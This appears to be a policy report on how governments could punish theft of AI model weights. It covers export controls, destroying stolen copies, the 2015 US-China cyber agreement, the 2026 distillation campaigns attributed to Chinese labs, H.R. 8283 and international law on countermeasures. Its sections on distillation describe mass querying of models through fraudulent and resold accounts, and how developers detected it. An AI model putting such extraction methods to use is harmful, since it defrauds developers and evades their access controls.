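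The episode shows how fast Commerce can act when it wants to, which matters for retaliation. Commerce could use the same type of letter to require American chip suppliers to get a licence before selling to a laboratory suspected of stealing weights. It already sends such letters fairly regularly to companies that sell chips and chip-making equipment to China. Its power to stop an American cloud company from renting computing time to the laboratory is less certain, because that again involves remote access. Blocking sanctions would close this gap, since they forbid Americans from dealing with the laboratory at all.

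The speed also has a drawback. Anthropic's foreign customers had done nothing wrong but lost a product they had paid for, and other American developers' customers will have noticed. An emergency order against a thief should name the thief and leave everyone else's access alone.

### Disabling the stolen copy

Even if all these penalties worked as intended, the thief could still have a working model. Governments therefore also need to consider denial of use, which means stopping the thief from running the stolen model. They can cut off the thief's access to computing power or find and destroy the copies.

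Cutting off a thief's computing power is better at limiting how much they can use a stolen model than at stopping them from using it. Eight Nvidia H200 chips fit in one server and together have about 1.1 terabytes of memory, so one server might be enough to run a one-terabyte model for a small team. A spy agency that wants help finding software flaws could manage with a few such servers, but a company with millions of users, or a laboratory that wants thousands of copies working on research at once, needs many more.

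Export controls also cannot take back chips that the thief already owns, and writers disagree about how much controls on new chips achieve. FDD (2025), a hawkish Washington think-tank, argues that well-designed controls delay and degrade China's ability to train and field frontier AI. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) accepts that they limit Chinese companies' computing power, but points out that DeepSeek still developed highly competitive models and that more efficient software lets developers do more with fewer chips. Much of this debate is about who will lead in AI over many years. A stolen model loses value over time, so a delay of several months matters a good deal. The efficiency gains are more worrying, because they also reduce the number of chips a thief needs to run the model.

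Destroying the copies is harder. In the first hours after a theft, the file may sit on one rented server, and a cooperative hosting company could wipe it. A thief who gets it home can put it on several disks and keep some of them offline, where no hacker can reach them. The thief needs just one surviving copy to make more. If a government has an 80% chance of finding and destroying any given copy, its chance of destroying all of them is 33% with five copies and 11% with ten. These figures assume that finding one copy doesn't help to find the others. A well-placed spy could improve the odds, but would have to learn about every disk.

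Police have deleted unwanted software from many machines at once. In January 2025 the Justice Department said the FBI had removed PlugX, a program used by hackers linked to China, from more than 4,000 American computers. The FBI had court warrants and help from the French police, and its task was much easier because PlugX would delete itself on command. Stolen weights have no such command, and an American warrant has no legal force over a foreign government's computers.

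A covert operation could reach some foreign servers, but judging by past operations, the effect might be temporary. According to press reports, US Cyber Command, the military's hacking force, cut off internet access at a Russian company known for political propaganda on the day of the 2018 midterm elections and for a short time afterwards. An interruption of a few days can protect an election, but it does much less to stop someone who expects to use a stolen model for a year, unless the operation also destroys the file or damages the chips. Such an operation might also violate international law.

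If anyone publishes the weights, preventing their use becomes practically impossible. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, argues that developers lose control once weights are public and that export controls then work only at the right chokepoints. Chips are the obvious chokepoint, but controls on them would have to limit everyone who might misuse the model, including people who took no part in stealing it.

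This creates a conflict between punishing a thief and disabling the stolen copy. An accusation gives the thief a reason to make more copies and move them offline, and a thief who expects to lose its chips might publish the weights out of spite or sell them while it can. A government that knows where the only copy is should therefore try to destroy it before announcing any penalty. If copies have already spread, secrecy matters less and the government may as well punish the thief openly.

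### The indictment of 2014 and the agreement of 2015

The best-known attempt to change a state's behaviour began in May 2014, when American prosecutors charged five Chinese army officers. The 31-count indictment accused them of hacking five companies and a trade union in the nuclear, metals and solar industries. None of the officers has stood trial. China denied the charges and withdrew from a joint working group on cyber issues. One of the victims, U.S. Steel, could not readily turn the indictment into compensation. It later asked American trade officials to ban Chinese steel that it said rivals had made with its stolen secrets, but dropped that claim in 2017.

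The US government then prepared a stronger threat. Obama signed Executive Order 13694 in April 2015, and in late August the Washington Post reported that officials were drawing up sanctions on Chinese companies that had benefited from hacking. Xi Jinping was due in Washington for a state visit the following month. China sent its security chief ahead to negotiate, and on 25 September the two presidents announced an agreement that neither government would conduct or knowingly support the theft of business secrets by computer to give its companies an advantage.

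Intrusions fell, but the decline began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement. In June 2016 the security firm FireEye, which tracked 72 groups it suspected of operating from China, reported that the number of networks they broke into had dropped by about 90% over two years. Another security firm, CrowdStrike, said that hackers it linked to China had tried to break into at least seven American technology and drug companies in the three weeks after the presidents' announcement.

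Four explanations have some support:

- **American pressure.** The fall began soon after the indictment and continued as the threat of sanctions grew. The indictment alone can hardly explain the agreement, which came 16 months later, just after the reports of sanctions.
- **Reform of the Chinese army.** Xi was fighting corruption and bringing the army under tighter control. Officers had less freedom to hack for companies on the side, and this might have happened without any American action.
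- **Public exposure.** Mandiant's 2013 report on one army unit made the unit's methods easier to recognise, so the hackers had to replace them.
- **Better concealment.** Work moved from the army to the Ministry of State Security and its contractors, who were harder to detect.

The last explanation would mean that FireEye's figure exaggerates the fall. If intrusions had only halved, from 100 to 50, but the share detected had dropped from 60% to 12%, known intrusions would still have fallen by 90%, from 60 to six. These numbers are invented and probably too extreme, since American officials also believed that the improvement was real.

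It didn't last. In November 2018 Rob Joyce, a senior official at the NSA, said that China was well outside the terms of the agreement, although the number of attacks had dropped dramatically after it. The following month, prosecutors charged two men with working alongside the Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 American technology companies, among others. By then the two countries were in a trade war, so China had less to lose by antagonizing the United States. Blocking sanctions have continued since, with no obvious sign that the hacking has stopped. In January 2025 the Treasury sanctioned a Shanghai hacker affiliated with the ministry and a company in Sichuan for serious intrusions, according to Hoy's *EE.UU sanciona a ciberactores vinculados a China*.

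American pressure probably helped bring about the quieter years, and the threat of sanctions on companies seems to have contributed more than the charges against officers who would never stand trial. The companies had foreign business to protect, and the threat came just before a summit that Xi wanted to go well. The United States can't count on such timing after a theft of weights.

Two or three years of restraint would still help AI developers, because most of today's models will be obsolete by then. But the 2015 agreement covered only theft that helps companies compete, so a state that stole a frontier model for military or intelligence use would not have broken it.

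## The 2026 dispute over distillation as a test of retaliation

The 2015 agreement dealt with hackers who broke into companies' networks. The 2026 dispute between American and Chinese AI developers is about distillation, which requires neither a break-in nor the theft of weights. It is still the closest thing to a test of retaliation over AI models, because American companies took the steps that a victim of weight theft would have to take: they detected large-scale copying, named the firms they held responsible and asked the US government to punish them.

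### From the first disclosures to the threat of sanctions

Three American developers made accusations of distillation in February 2026. OpenAI told a House committee on China that employees of the Chinese laboratory DeepSeek had written code to collect its models' answers automatically and had bypassed its access restrictions. Google reported that similar attempts on its Gemini models had increased over the previous year. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China's AI Distillation Campaigns* (2026) summarises both disclosures.

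Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with the company's model Claude. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so the laboratories got access through resellers.

| Laboratory | Exchanges | What it was after | Anthropic's main grounds for naming it |
|---|---|---|---|
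| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, the grading of answers, and replies that would pass Chinese censorship | Shared payment methods, coordinated timing, and account data that led to specific researchers |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Tool use, coding, data analysis and computer vision | Account data that matched the public profiles of senior staff |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding and tool use | Account data, infrastructure, and timing that matched its published product plans |

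DeepSeek, the best known of the three, accounts for less than 1% of the exchanges.

The White House responded on 23 April with a memorandum by Michael Kratsios, director of its Office of Science and Technology Policy. Kratsios accused foreign entities, mainly in China, of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns to distill U.S. frontier AI systems" (quoted in Just Security's *From Diagnosis to Deterrence*, 2026). He promised to share information with American developers, help them improve their defences, and explore ways to hold the distillers accountable. The next day, the State Department reportedly sent Beijing a formal message and told American diplomats to warn other governments.

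The memorandum doesn't seem to have deterred anyone. In June, Anthropic accused Alibaba of distillation in a letter to Senators Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, according to Tom's Hardware (2026). *America Won't Beat the Distillation Ecosystem* (Uren, 2026) reports 28.8 million exchanges through more than 25,000 accounts between 22 April and 5 June. If Anthropic is right, the campaign began the day before the memorandum and continued for six weeks after it.

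On 22 July a top White House official accused Moonshot of covertly distilling Anthropic's Fable model to build its Kimi K3 (Johnson, 2026, *White House accuses Chinese company of distilling Anthropic’s Fable*). The official also alleged that Moonshot had used banned Nvidia chips, but Nvidia's chief disagreed (Stan, 2026, *White House*). Moonshot denies that Kimi K3's gains came from distillation and attributes them to changes in the model's architecture.

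Some evidence supports the accusation. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published in September, reports one distillation case targeting its newest class of models and rules out attempts on Mythos, so the target was presumably Fable. But the export controls described in the last section kept Fable offline from 12 to 30 June, leaving less time to distil it before Kimi K3 came out.

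Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened sanctions, and China considered counter-restrictions. Meanwhile, the distillation campaigns seem to have grown. In September Anthropic attributed new campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories, and The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) puts Anthropic's count at nearly 200 million exchanges, more than ten times the figure for February. Some of the increase may reflect better detection.

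### How H.R. 8283 would identify and punish distillers

The main proposal in Congress is H.R. 8283, the Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026. Its official title describes a bill to stop foreign adversaries from threatening national security by "extracting key technical features of closed-source, American-owned artificial intelligence models". In the text that two Republicans introduced on 15 April, U.S. Congress' *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026), the process has four steps:

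1. Within 180 days of the bill becoming law, the Secretary of State determines which foreign parties have carried out "model extraction attacks" and which have supplied the fraudulent accounts.
2. The State Department publishes the attackers' names on a list, for up to five years.
3. Within 210 days, the committee in charge of the Entity List votes on whether to add offenders and the companies they own.
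4. The president may freeze the offenders' American property.

The bill defines an extraction attack as drawing out a closed model's capabilities without permission in order to build or improve another model. The querying must also bypass access controls, use fraudulent credentials, or break terms of service that forbid training on the model's outputs. Officials may infer the purpose from circumstances such as the volume and timing of the queries, the use of coordinated accounts, or a match with another model's development schedule. The definition sets no standard of proof.

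The definition of an offender is also very broad and covers any foreign person who attempts such an attack on an American model. A student in Paris who trained a small model on a chatbot's answers, in breach of its terms of service, could in theory be put on the public list, while an American student who did the same could not.

何 (2026) reports similar objections in *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新*. Critics say terms of service are a poor basis for federal sanctions because they are private contracts that vary between companies and change often. They would require both deliberate account fraud and systematic extraction, and they want the government to publish a summary of the evidence against everyone it names. Their definition is clearly better because it would spare the student and still cover the campaigns that Anthropic describes. The evidence summary would be harder to publish, because the bill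 forbids officials to publish a developer's confidential information without its permission, and most of the evidence comes from developers.

On a literal reading, the vote on the Entity List covers only attacks that take place after officials finish their assessment. If they took the full 180 days, the vote would cover at most 30 days of attacks and none of the 2026 campaigns. Some amnesty for past attacks is reasonable, since a laboratory has more reason to stop if stopping spares it the penalty, but the sponsors probably did not intend to hold only one vote, covering a month of attacks. The president's power to freeze property does extend to earlier attacks.

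That power is optional, which Just Security considers a strength. The president could delay sanctions, attach conditions, or trade them for a promise to stop, none of which mandatory sanctions would allow. The commitment results in Baliga and colleagues' model count against this view, because a laboratory that expects the president to bargain has less to fear. The president would not have to explain inaction under H.R. 8283 to Congress, whereas the 2022 trade-secrets law requires an explanation for a waiver. The bill's public list would still make inaction more embarrassing, which in the "blame game" makes silence less attractive.

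### The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's amendments

The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 43 votes to none on 22 April, after an amendment that moved the State Department's duties to Commerce. IAPS's *AI Distillation Attacks* (2026) supports the bill but asks for further changes:

- **Cooperation between companies.** Officials would investigate the legal barriers that stop developers from warning one another. Just Security cites a Bloomberg report that developers share little about distillation because they are unsure what competition law allows.
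- **Sharing within government.** Commerce could pass developers' confidential reports to other agencies that need them for decisions on sanctions.
- **Government purchasing.** Federal agencies could not use models made by the companies that the bill targets, with exceptions for national security and research.
- **Trade secrets.** The law would treat identified attackers as having taken part in a significant theft of trade secrets, which would help to bring them under the 2022 law.
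- **Longer monitoring.** Officials would update their findings at least once a year for five years, instead of three, and would also study how to prevent attacks and respond to them.

The amendment on trade secrets would change the most, because the 2022 law has stronger sanctions and makes them the default for anyone the president names. It would also settle by statute whether a model's answers can be trade secrets, which lawyers still dispute. Developers sell these answers to any paying customer, so they are not obviously secret, even when a rival collects many of them. The case for secrecy is stronger for the hidden reasoning that some models produce before they answer, because developers try to keep it from users.

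Both sets of amendments leave a more basic gap in the protection of weights. The bill's preamble lists model weights among what foreigners may acquire through extraction attacks, but the bill defines an attack in terms of querying a model. A spy who copied the weight file from a server without querying the model would probably not have committed "model theft" under the Model Theft Act.

### No known penalty by December

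By early December 2026 there was no sign that the US government had sanctioned a laboratory or put one on the Entity List for distillation. Talks between the two governments on AI had produced no known agreement on distillation. The Lobby's *Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) shows that a committee approved the bill in April but shows no vote in the full House, and there was no sign of one later. Hansen (2026) was still urging Congress to pass the bill in mid-November, in *The Case for Distillation Regulation in the AI Race*.

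If the bill does not pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it has to start again. Supporters had hoped to attach it to the annual defence bill. But the provisions that lawmakers were circulating for the defence bill in November came from measures on chips, such as the AI OVERWATCH Act, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*.

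The government did not need a new law to act. Just Security argues that the public evidence already meets the low standard for the Entity List and proposes three stages of pressure. Commerce would first list DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. A new executive order would then stop American cloud companies from renting them computing power for training, and freeze the property of the individuals and resellers involved. Full blocking sanctions on the laboratories would follow only if the distillation continued.

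In June, Malay Mail (2026) carried a report, based on two unnamed people, that the administration had held back Entity List entries for DeepSeek and more than 100 other companies to avoid raising tensions with China. A government committee had already approved listings that Commerce then didn't publish. H.R. 8283 would require that committee to vote, which it had already done in this case.

CSIS's *Entity List Additions Cool to Their Slowest Pace Since 2008* (2026) finds that Commerce added companies to the Entity List every 35 days on average from 2018 to 2024, but added none between October 2025 and late June 2026. Commerce added the Singaporean company Megaspeed and six others on 23 November, but Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* gives the reason as suspected diversion of AI chips to China.

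Trade policy sometimes undermined efforts to counter the threat. While Alibaba was allegedly running its campaign, the Commerce Department had approved the sale of 75,000 advanced American chips to it, according to licensing records described by Lau and colleagues. None had shipped by May, and Nvidia later halted H200 chip shipments to China. As part of a trade truce, the government had also suspended a rule that extends Entity List restrictions to a listed company's subsidiaries. Without that rule, some listed Chinese companies have set up new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks.

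To apply the earlier deterrence formula with invented figures, suppose that developers detect 80% of large campaigns and correctly attribute 75% of those, but the government punishes only 5% of the firms they name. A distiller then has a 3% chance of punishment. Perfect detection would raise this only to 3.75%, while it would rise to 30% if the government punished half of the named firms.

The reluctance has limits, as the October sanctions over Linwei Ding's theft from Google showed, though a jury had already convicted him. A penalty could badly hurt Alibaba, which has shares listed in New York and customers around the world, but it would also be a much larger step in a trade dispute.

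### How well companies detected and identified the distillers

The companies did well at detection, considering how ordinary the traffic looks. Alibaba's alleged campaign averaged about 26 exchanges per account per day, which a busy programmer could easily match. Anthropic gives the example of a request for careful data analysis, which would be harmless by itself and stands out only when hundreds of coordinated accounts send variations of it tens of thousands of times. Anthropic noticed MiniMax's campaign before MiniMax had released the model it was training. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours.

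The companies' attribution is more open to challenge. Account data that matches a senior employee's public profile is strong evidence if it is accurate, but outsiders can't inspect it. Anthropic also competes with the firms it accuses and has long supported restrictions on selling them chips. Its account is more believable because OpenAI and Google reported similar activity, other companies saw some of the same actors on their own systems, and Kratsios claimed that the government had its own information. But a neutral reader still can't check the case against a particular laboratory.

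The market in resold access makes attribution harder. Uren, drawing on research by Zilan Qian, describes resellers who serve professors, students, programmers and hobbyists in China, often at 70% to 90% below the official price. The resellers keep records of their customers' conversations with American models and sell the records to AI developers. A laboratory can therefore train on millions of Claude's answers without ever querying Claude. It is unclear whether H.R. 8283 would count that laboratory as an attacker, since the bill's definition depends on querying, though the reseller could qualify as a supplier of fraudulent accounts.

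### Whether the distillers gained much

The number of exchanges doesn't show how much a model improved. Just Security concedes that outsiders can't easily measure the benefit, which probably varies with the skill being copied and how well the laboratory uses the data. It also cites an estimate that Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average since 2023, and IAPS gives a more recent figure of about eight months for open models. Distillation has evidently not closed the gap, though it might have kept it from being wider.

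The best evidence of a benefit is a delay that came after access became harder. Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, missed the planned November release of its GLM-5.5 model. One unnamed person told Reuters that better safeguards against distillation were part of the reason, according to The Business Times. If losing access to answers from American models delayed GLM-5.5, Z.AI was relying on them. But this is a single anonymous source, and people at a company with a late product have a reason to blame outsiders. Z.AI also released a smaller model that month which it says performs as well as models three or four times the size, so it has other ways to improve.

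Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution says in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that defences against distillation mostly affect post-training, in which a developer refines a model for particular tasks. They therefore slow the updates between major releases, while limits on computing power affect pretraining, which builds the basic abilities of a new flagship model. On this view, distillation matters a good deal but can't replace the training of a large model.

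### Theft, or a breach of contract

Those who call distillation theft cite the fraud involved and the consequences. The resellers used false identities and stolen payment cards and access keys, sometimes at the expense of legitimate customers. Anthropic warns that distilled models are unlikely to keep the original's safeguards, and that Chinese laboratories can pass the abilities on to the military. FDD Action's *H.R. 8283, Deterring American AI Model Theft Act of 2026* (2026) adds that the campaigns let China evade American chip controls.

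Their opponents reply that distillation is a standard technique, as Anthropic and Kratsios both accept, and that the law on it is unsettled. Osmonbekov (2026) notes that current export controls don't cover unauthorised distillation at scale. American developers also trained their own models on other people's work. According to Fortune (2026), Anthropic paid $1.5 billion in 2025 to settle a lawsuit by authors who accused it of downloading their books from pirate libraries.

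Just Security answers that authors can sue American companies in American courts, whereas Chinese laboratories are largely out of reach, and that the danger from military use doesn't depend on whether Anthropic behaved well. This seems a sound defence of government action. But the charge of hypocrisy still makes it somewhat harder for a government to get other countries to treat distillation as shameful, because some of the people it has to persuade think American developers did much the same.

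The fraud is the strongest ground for a penalty, and a sanction based on it would be easier to defend than one based on a disputed theory of who owns a model's answers. Paying with a stolen card is a crime whoever owns them, and American law on unauthorised access to computers may cover the use of false credentials.

### Bystanders and China's possible reply

Some American companies have built products on Chinese open models, whose weights anyone can download. Adding a Chinese laboratory to the Entity List would affect these companies only slightly, because a listing mainly restricts what Americans supply to the laboratory, though cloud companies would have to screen their customers more carefully. Blocking sanctions would interfere with payments, hosting and licences, and would leave companies unsure whether they could keep using a model they already had. The government could reduce this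 disruption with exemptions and a wind-down period. But no sanction can withdraw an open model that has already been released, and other Chinese laboratories can learn from it even if its maker is sanctioned.

China can't do much to American AI laboratories, which have little business there. But it can restrict exports of critical minerals, as it has done before, and Just Security points out that the United States has little capacity to separate heavy rare earths. American retaliation for distillation might therefore end up hurting American manufacturers that have nothing to do with AI.

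### Defences did more than threats

Uren predicted in July that the market in resold access would adapt to almost any restriction short of a ban. The export controls that took Fable offline would have stopped distillation, but only by cutting off every user. Z.AI's delay suggests that companies' own defences can do better than Uren expected. MeriTalk's *Bipartisan Bill Would Task NIST With AI Cyber Defense Standards* describes a bill in Congress, proposed in October, that calls for voluntary standards for defending against distillation but sets no deadline for writing them.

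The government's strongest measure was also a form of denial. Since 19 November, certain overseas data centres have needed a licence to rent large amounts of advanced computing power to companies headquartered in China. In the spring, IAPS had called for attention to this gap. A person familiar with Moonshot's operations expects the time between its major releases to grow from about six months to more than a year if it loses all its overseas computing power.

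But the rule applies to Chinese companies whether or not they distil, so it gives them no reason to stop. It may even make distillation more attractive to a laboratory that no longer has the means to experiment. A company that has already been penalised also has less to lose by distilling. Zhipu has been on the Entity List since January 2025, for helping to modernise China's military, and Anthropic still named it among the distillers in September.

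Commerce could use the new rule to deter distillation. Some data centres that already serve Chinese customers must get permission by 17 February 2027 to continue, and Commerce will decide case by case. It could say that a laboratory's record on distillation will affect the decision. Moonshot, which relies heavily on overseas data centres, would then have something to gain by stopping distillation.

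### Differences between distillation and stolen weights

The government would probably also hesitate to retaliate for a theft of weights. The same officials would decide, with the same concerns about summits and mineral supplies, and they would again depend on evidence from a company that competes with the accused. If a state had ordered the theft, they would have to confront a government instead of a start-up. But a stolen frontier model would be a much more serious loss, so their restraint over distillation is only a rough guide to what they would do.

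The companies' success at detecting distillation carries over much less well to weight theft. A distiller has to query the developer's service millions of times, and the developer learns from each campaign how to spot the next. Someone who steals weights may need only a day or so to copy them, perhaps from a server nobody is watching. Better defences can reduce the value of distillation even after it has begun, but they can't make stolen weights less useful.

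Bargaining with a weight thief would also be harder. The plan for gradual pressure on distillers assumes that they can stop and that the government can then relent, whereas a weight thief has already taken the model. Officials could still negotiate over how the thief uses it and whether it steals another, but a promise not to use a file in secret is almost impossible to check.

The legal case, however, would be much clearer. Properly guarded weights are more likely to qualify as a trade secret than answers a developer sells to the public, so the 2022 law could apply without amendment. Benefit would also be easier to prove, since a copy of the weights performs like the original and a provenance test might identify it. The charge of hypocrisy would be much weaker, because training on other people's books is very different from breaking into a rival's servers. Congress could remove the remaining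 doubt by extending H.R. 8283 to anyone who copies a closed model's weights, or who knowingly buys or runs a stolen copy.

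## What international law allows, and how retaliation could escalate

An American court would probably readily call the copying of well-guarded weights theft. But if a foreign government copied them, the United States would also have to consider what international law allows states to do to each other, and that law may not prohibit the copying.

### Spying, sovereignty and remote copying

No treaty bans espionage in peacetime. Most countries punish foreign spies under their own criminal law while employing spies abroad, so an unwritten ban has had little chance to develop. CCDCOE's *Peacetime cyber espionage*, an entry in a legal handbook from a NATO-accredited research centre in Estonia, gives the usual view that spying by computer does not in itself break international law, although the method may. The entry relies on the *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a study of the law on cyber operations by an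 international group of experts. *The Riddle of the Sands*, however, argues that peacetime espionage is usually clearly unlawful. Under either view, a lawyer has to ask whether the spy broke some other rule to gain access.

The rule most likely to apply is sovereignty, a state's authority over its own territory, but states disagree about when hacking from abroad violates it. France considers any unauthorised penetration of its systems by another state a violation. Iran has taken a similar position and expressly includes private systems, which would cover a developer's data centre. The Tallinn experts look for something more, such as physical presence, damage, lost functionality or interference with government functions. Canada, Germany and the Netherlands have endorsed their approach.

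The United States is more permissive still. In 2020 the Defense Department's chief lawyer found too little consistent state practice to conclude that international law generally prohibits remote operations in another state's territory. In a 2021 statement, the United States accepted that some of these operations could be unlawful, but said that not all are, and that this is clearest for those with little or no effect.

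Copying a file doesn't damage or interrupt anything, so remote theft of weights probably breaks the French rule but not the Tallinn or American one. The American position protects American intelligence work, and American officials would have to qualify that position before they could accuse a weight thief of breaking international law.

Stealing data in person is harder to defend under international law than stealing it remotely. CCDCOE's *Scenario 09* describes a case in which a foreign military unit copies hundreds of terabytes of data from technology companies, with help from a diplomat and a company insider. The unit works from its own country and does not violate the victim state's sovereignty. The diplomat may have violated it, and the insider may have too if the foreign state was instructing them. Using the embassy for spying also breaks diplomatic law.

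How the weights are stolen therefore matters more than how much is taken. A developer that isolates its network, as the SL5 draft requires, pushes foreign states towards bribing engineers and planting devices. Those methods would give the victim a better legal case.

### The norm against commercial theft

In November 2015, two months after the agreement between Obama and Xi, the G20 leaders similarly affirmed that no country should steal intellectual property by computer "with the intent of providing competitive advantages to companies or commercial sectors" (text reproduced by Lawfare). They also welcomed a report written that year by a United Nations group of government experts. CCDCOE notes that the report does not mention economic cyber espionage, although some accounts credit the experts with the norm too.

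A G20 communiqué is a political promise. According to CCDCOE, the prevailing opinion is that it has not led to a binding rule, and states do not agree that existing trade treaties protect companies' secrets from foreign spies. The promise also seems to have had little effect. *State-sponsored economic cyberespionage and the risk to nations’ prosperity*, a briefing note for a later G20 summit, concluded that the threat had become more significant than ever.

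The norm fits model weights particularly poorly because, like the agreement between Obama and Xi, it depends on the thief's intent. It doesn't forbid a spy agency to steal a model for intelligence work, but the agency could then pass a copy to a laboratory that sells a chatbot, giving that laboratory a competitive advantage. The agency can claim a military purpose at the time of the theft, and the victim may not learn of the commercial use until a year later. A military purpose would be hard to claim for a stolen solar-panel design, but it is plausible for a frontier model because almost any ministry could use one.

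A norm that protected weights would have to forbid stealing them for any purpose. The United States would also have to refrain from stealing foreign models, which its intelligence agencies may be reluctant to do as Chinese models improve.

### Countermeasures and unfriendly acts

Retorsion is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation, such as expelling diplomats, withdrawing aid or imposing an embargo. A state needs no legal excuse for it, so it can use retorsion even in response to lawful spying. *Countermeasures of Others* notes that broad categories of sanctions are likely consistent with international law anyway.

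A countermeasure is an act that would normally be unlawful, such as suspending a treaty right or disabling a foreign government's server, but becomes lawful as a response to another state's unlawful act. The International Law Commission (2001), a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions for countermeasures in its articles on state responsibility, although states still argue about how many of those conditions are binding. Dias (2024), in *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, finds that the conditions apply to cyber operations and are flexible enough to work in that setting.

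| Condition | What it requires | Difficulty after a theft of weights |
|---|---|---|
| Unlawful act | The other state must really have broken an obligation | Remote copying may not break one |
| Attribution | A state must be responsible for the act | Proof may take months |
| Purpose | To make the state stop or repair the wrong, not to punish it | A penalty fixed in advance looks like punishment |
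| Warning | The victim must demand compliance, give notice and offer to negotiate, but can skip the last two if the matter is urgent | A warning gives the thief time to hide copies |
| Proportion | The response must be commensurate with the injury | The value of a lost lead is hard to measure |
| Reversibility | The victim must be able to resume its obligations, as far as possible | Wiping a server may destroy other data for good |
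| Absolute limits | No force, no breach of fundamental human rights, no violation of embassies or diplomats | These rule out bombing a data centre |

The condition on purpose causes the most difficulty for Karnofsky's retaliation provisions. Countermeasures have to end as soon as the other state complies, so a fixed two-year penalty for theft, imposed whatever the thief did afterwards, could not be justified as a countermeasure. A regime can avoid this problem by using only retorsion for its fixed penalties and reserving countermeasures for enforcing a demand, such as that the thief delete every copy and let someone verify the deletion.

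Countermeasures may also be unavailable once a theft is complete. Denmark holds that states may take them only while the illegal act continues. *Transnational State-Sponsored Cyber Economic Espionage* finds them typically unavailable because the spying may be over before the victim responds. The Commission disagrees and also allows countermeasures to obtain reparation after the act has ended. Otherwise a state could escape them by finishing quickly. The Commission's view seems better suited to weights, which a thief can copy in a day. But a state owes reparation only if the copying was unlawful.

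Two older disputes give some idea of what counts as proportionate. In the 1970s France refused to let Pan Am switch to a different-sized aircraft in London on its way to Paris, and the United States responded by suspending Air France's flights to Los Angeles. A tribunal considered the principle at stake as well as the airlines' losses, and found the suspension not clearly disproportionate. In the second dispute, Hungary abandoned a joint project on the Danube and Czechoslovakia then diverted the river. The International Court of Justice ruled against Czechoslovakia in 1997 because the diversion deprived Hungary of its fair share of the water.

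Under the first precedent, the United States could count the danger a stolen model poses as well as what it cost to train. But disabling a data centre that thousands of people use, because it holds one stolen file, looks more like diverting the river.

If a state retaliates against the wrong state, its response is unlawful, though good faith may reduce its responsibility. According to CCDCOE, international courts tend to ask for "clear and convincing evidence", which in practice means the claim is substantially more likely to be true than not. In the earlier example of a thief who might have been imitated, it is doubtful that a probability of 68% would meet this standard.

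The conditions for countermeasures are easiest to meet while the weights are still being copied. Disabling the receiving server for a few hours would interrupt the theft, do little harm and be simple to undo. But the victim must first know which state is responsible. Finland has complained that countermeasures should normally be taken during the wrongful act, yet attribution may be possible only afterwards. Dias sympathises but still regards prior attribution as indispensable.

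### One theft under three readings

Suppose a foreign intelligence agency, working from its own country, copies a frontier model from an American data centre. It sends the file through a rented server in the Netherlands and installs it in a state laboratory at home. American officials are almost certain who did it.

| American response | Is it lawful? |
|---|---|
| Expel diplomats, refuse visas, charge the officers | Yes, on every reading |
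| Put the laboratory on the Entity List | Usually, though a trade treaty may require the US to invoke a security exception |
| Freeze the laboratory's American property | Often, but freezing a state's own assets may need justification as a countermeasure |
| Suspend the landing rights of the other state's airline under a treaty | On the French reading, as a countermeasure, but probably not on the Tallinn or American one |
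| Delete the copy in the state laboratory | Disputed, as explained below |
| Wipe the Dutch server without asking | A countermeasure against the thief is no defence against a claim by the Netherlands |
| Destroy the laboratory's building or chips | Almost certainly not, since copying a file is not an armed attack |

The legal case for deleting the stolen copy depends on which reading of sovereignty applies. Under the French reading, the theft and the deletion both violate sovereignty, but the deletion could be a lawful countermeasure if the United States first demanded that the other state give up the file. Under the American reading, the theft was probably lawful, but a narrow operation that removed one file might be lawful too.

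The Tallinn test is the worst for the victim, because under it the theft was probably lawful while deleting the stolen weights may not be. Deletion changes the laboratory's systems, but the Tallinn experts could not agree whether deleting data is enough to violate sovereignty. A government that wants to keep the option of quietly deleting stolen weights has a reason not to claim that every intrusion is illegal, because its own would be illegal too.

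Allies can join in the expulsions and sanctions. Estonia thinks that uninjured states may also take countermeasures on a victim's behalf, but France rejects this and Canada sees too little state practice to support it. Dias finds that no such general right currently exists, though allies may help the victim take its own countermeasures if their help is otherwise lawful. The Netherlands would be the most useful ally in this case because its police could seize the rented server.

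In an extreme case, a state can also plead necessity, which doesn't depend on who was responsible. The state must show a grave and imminent danger to an essential interest and no other way to avert it. The theft of a model that could guide amateurs through making a dangerous virus might qualify, but the loss of a commercial lead would not.

### Whether companies may strike back

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act bars developers from breaking into a thief's server, even one abroad if it is used in a way that affects American commerce. The act exempts lawful investigations by police and intelligence agencies, but not victims trying to recover their property. A developer can help the FBI, but breaking into a foreign server itself might also be a crime in the country where the server is.

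Some members of Congress have tried to change this. The Active Cyber Defense Certainty Act, introduced in 2017 and again in 2019, would have protected some companies from prosecution for entering an attacker's computer to identify the attacker or disrupt the attack, if they notified the FBI first. The protection did not cover destroying other people's information, but it seems to have left a developer free to delete its own stolen weights. In 2025 Representative David Schweikert proposed reviving letters of marque, the licences that governments once gave to privateers, for use against cybercriminals. Congress has passed neither proposal.

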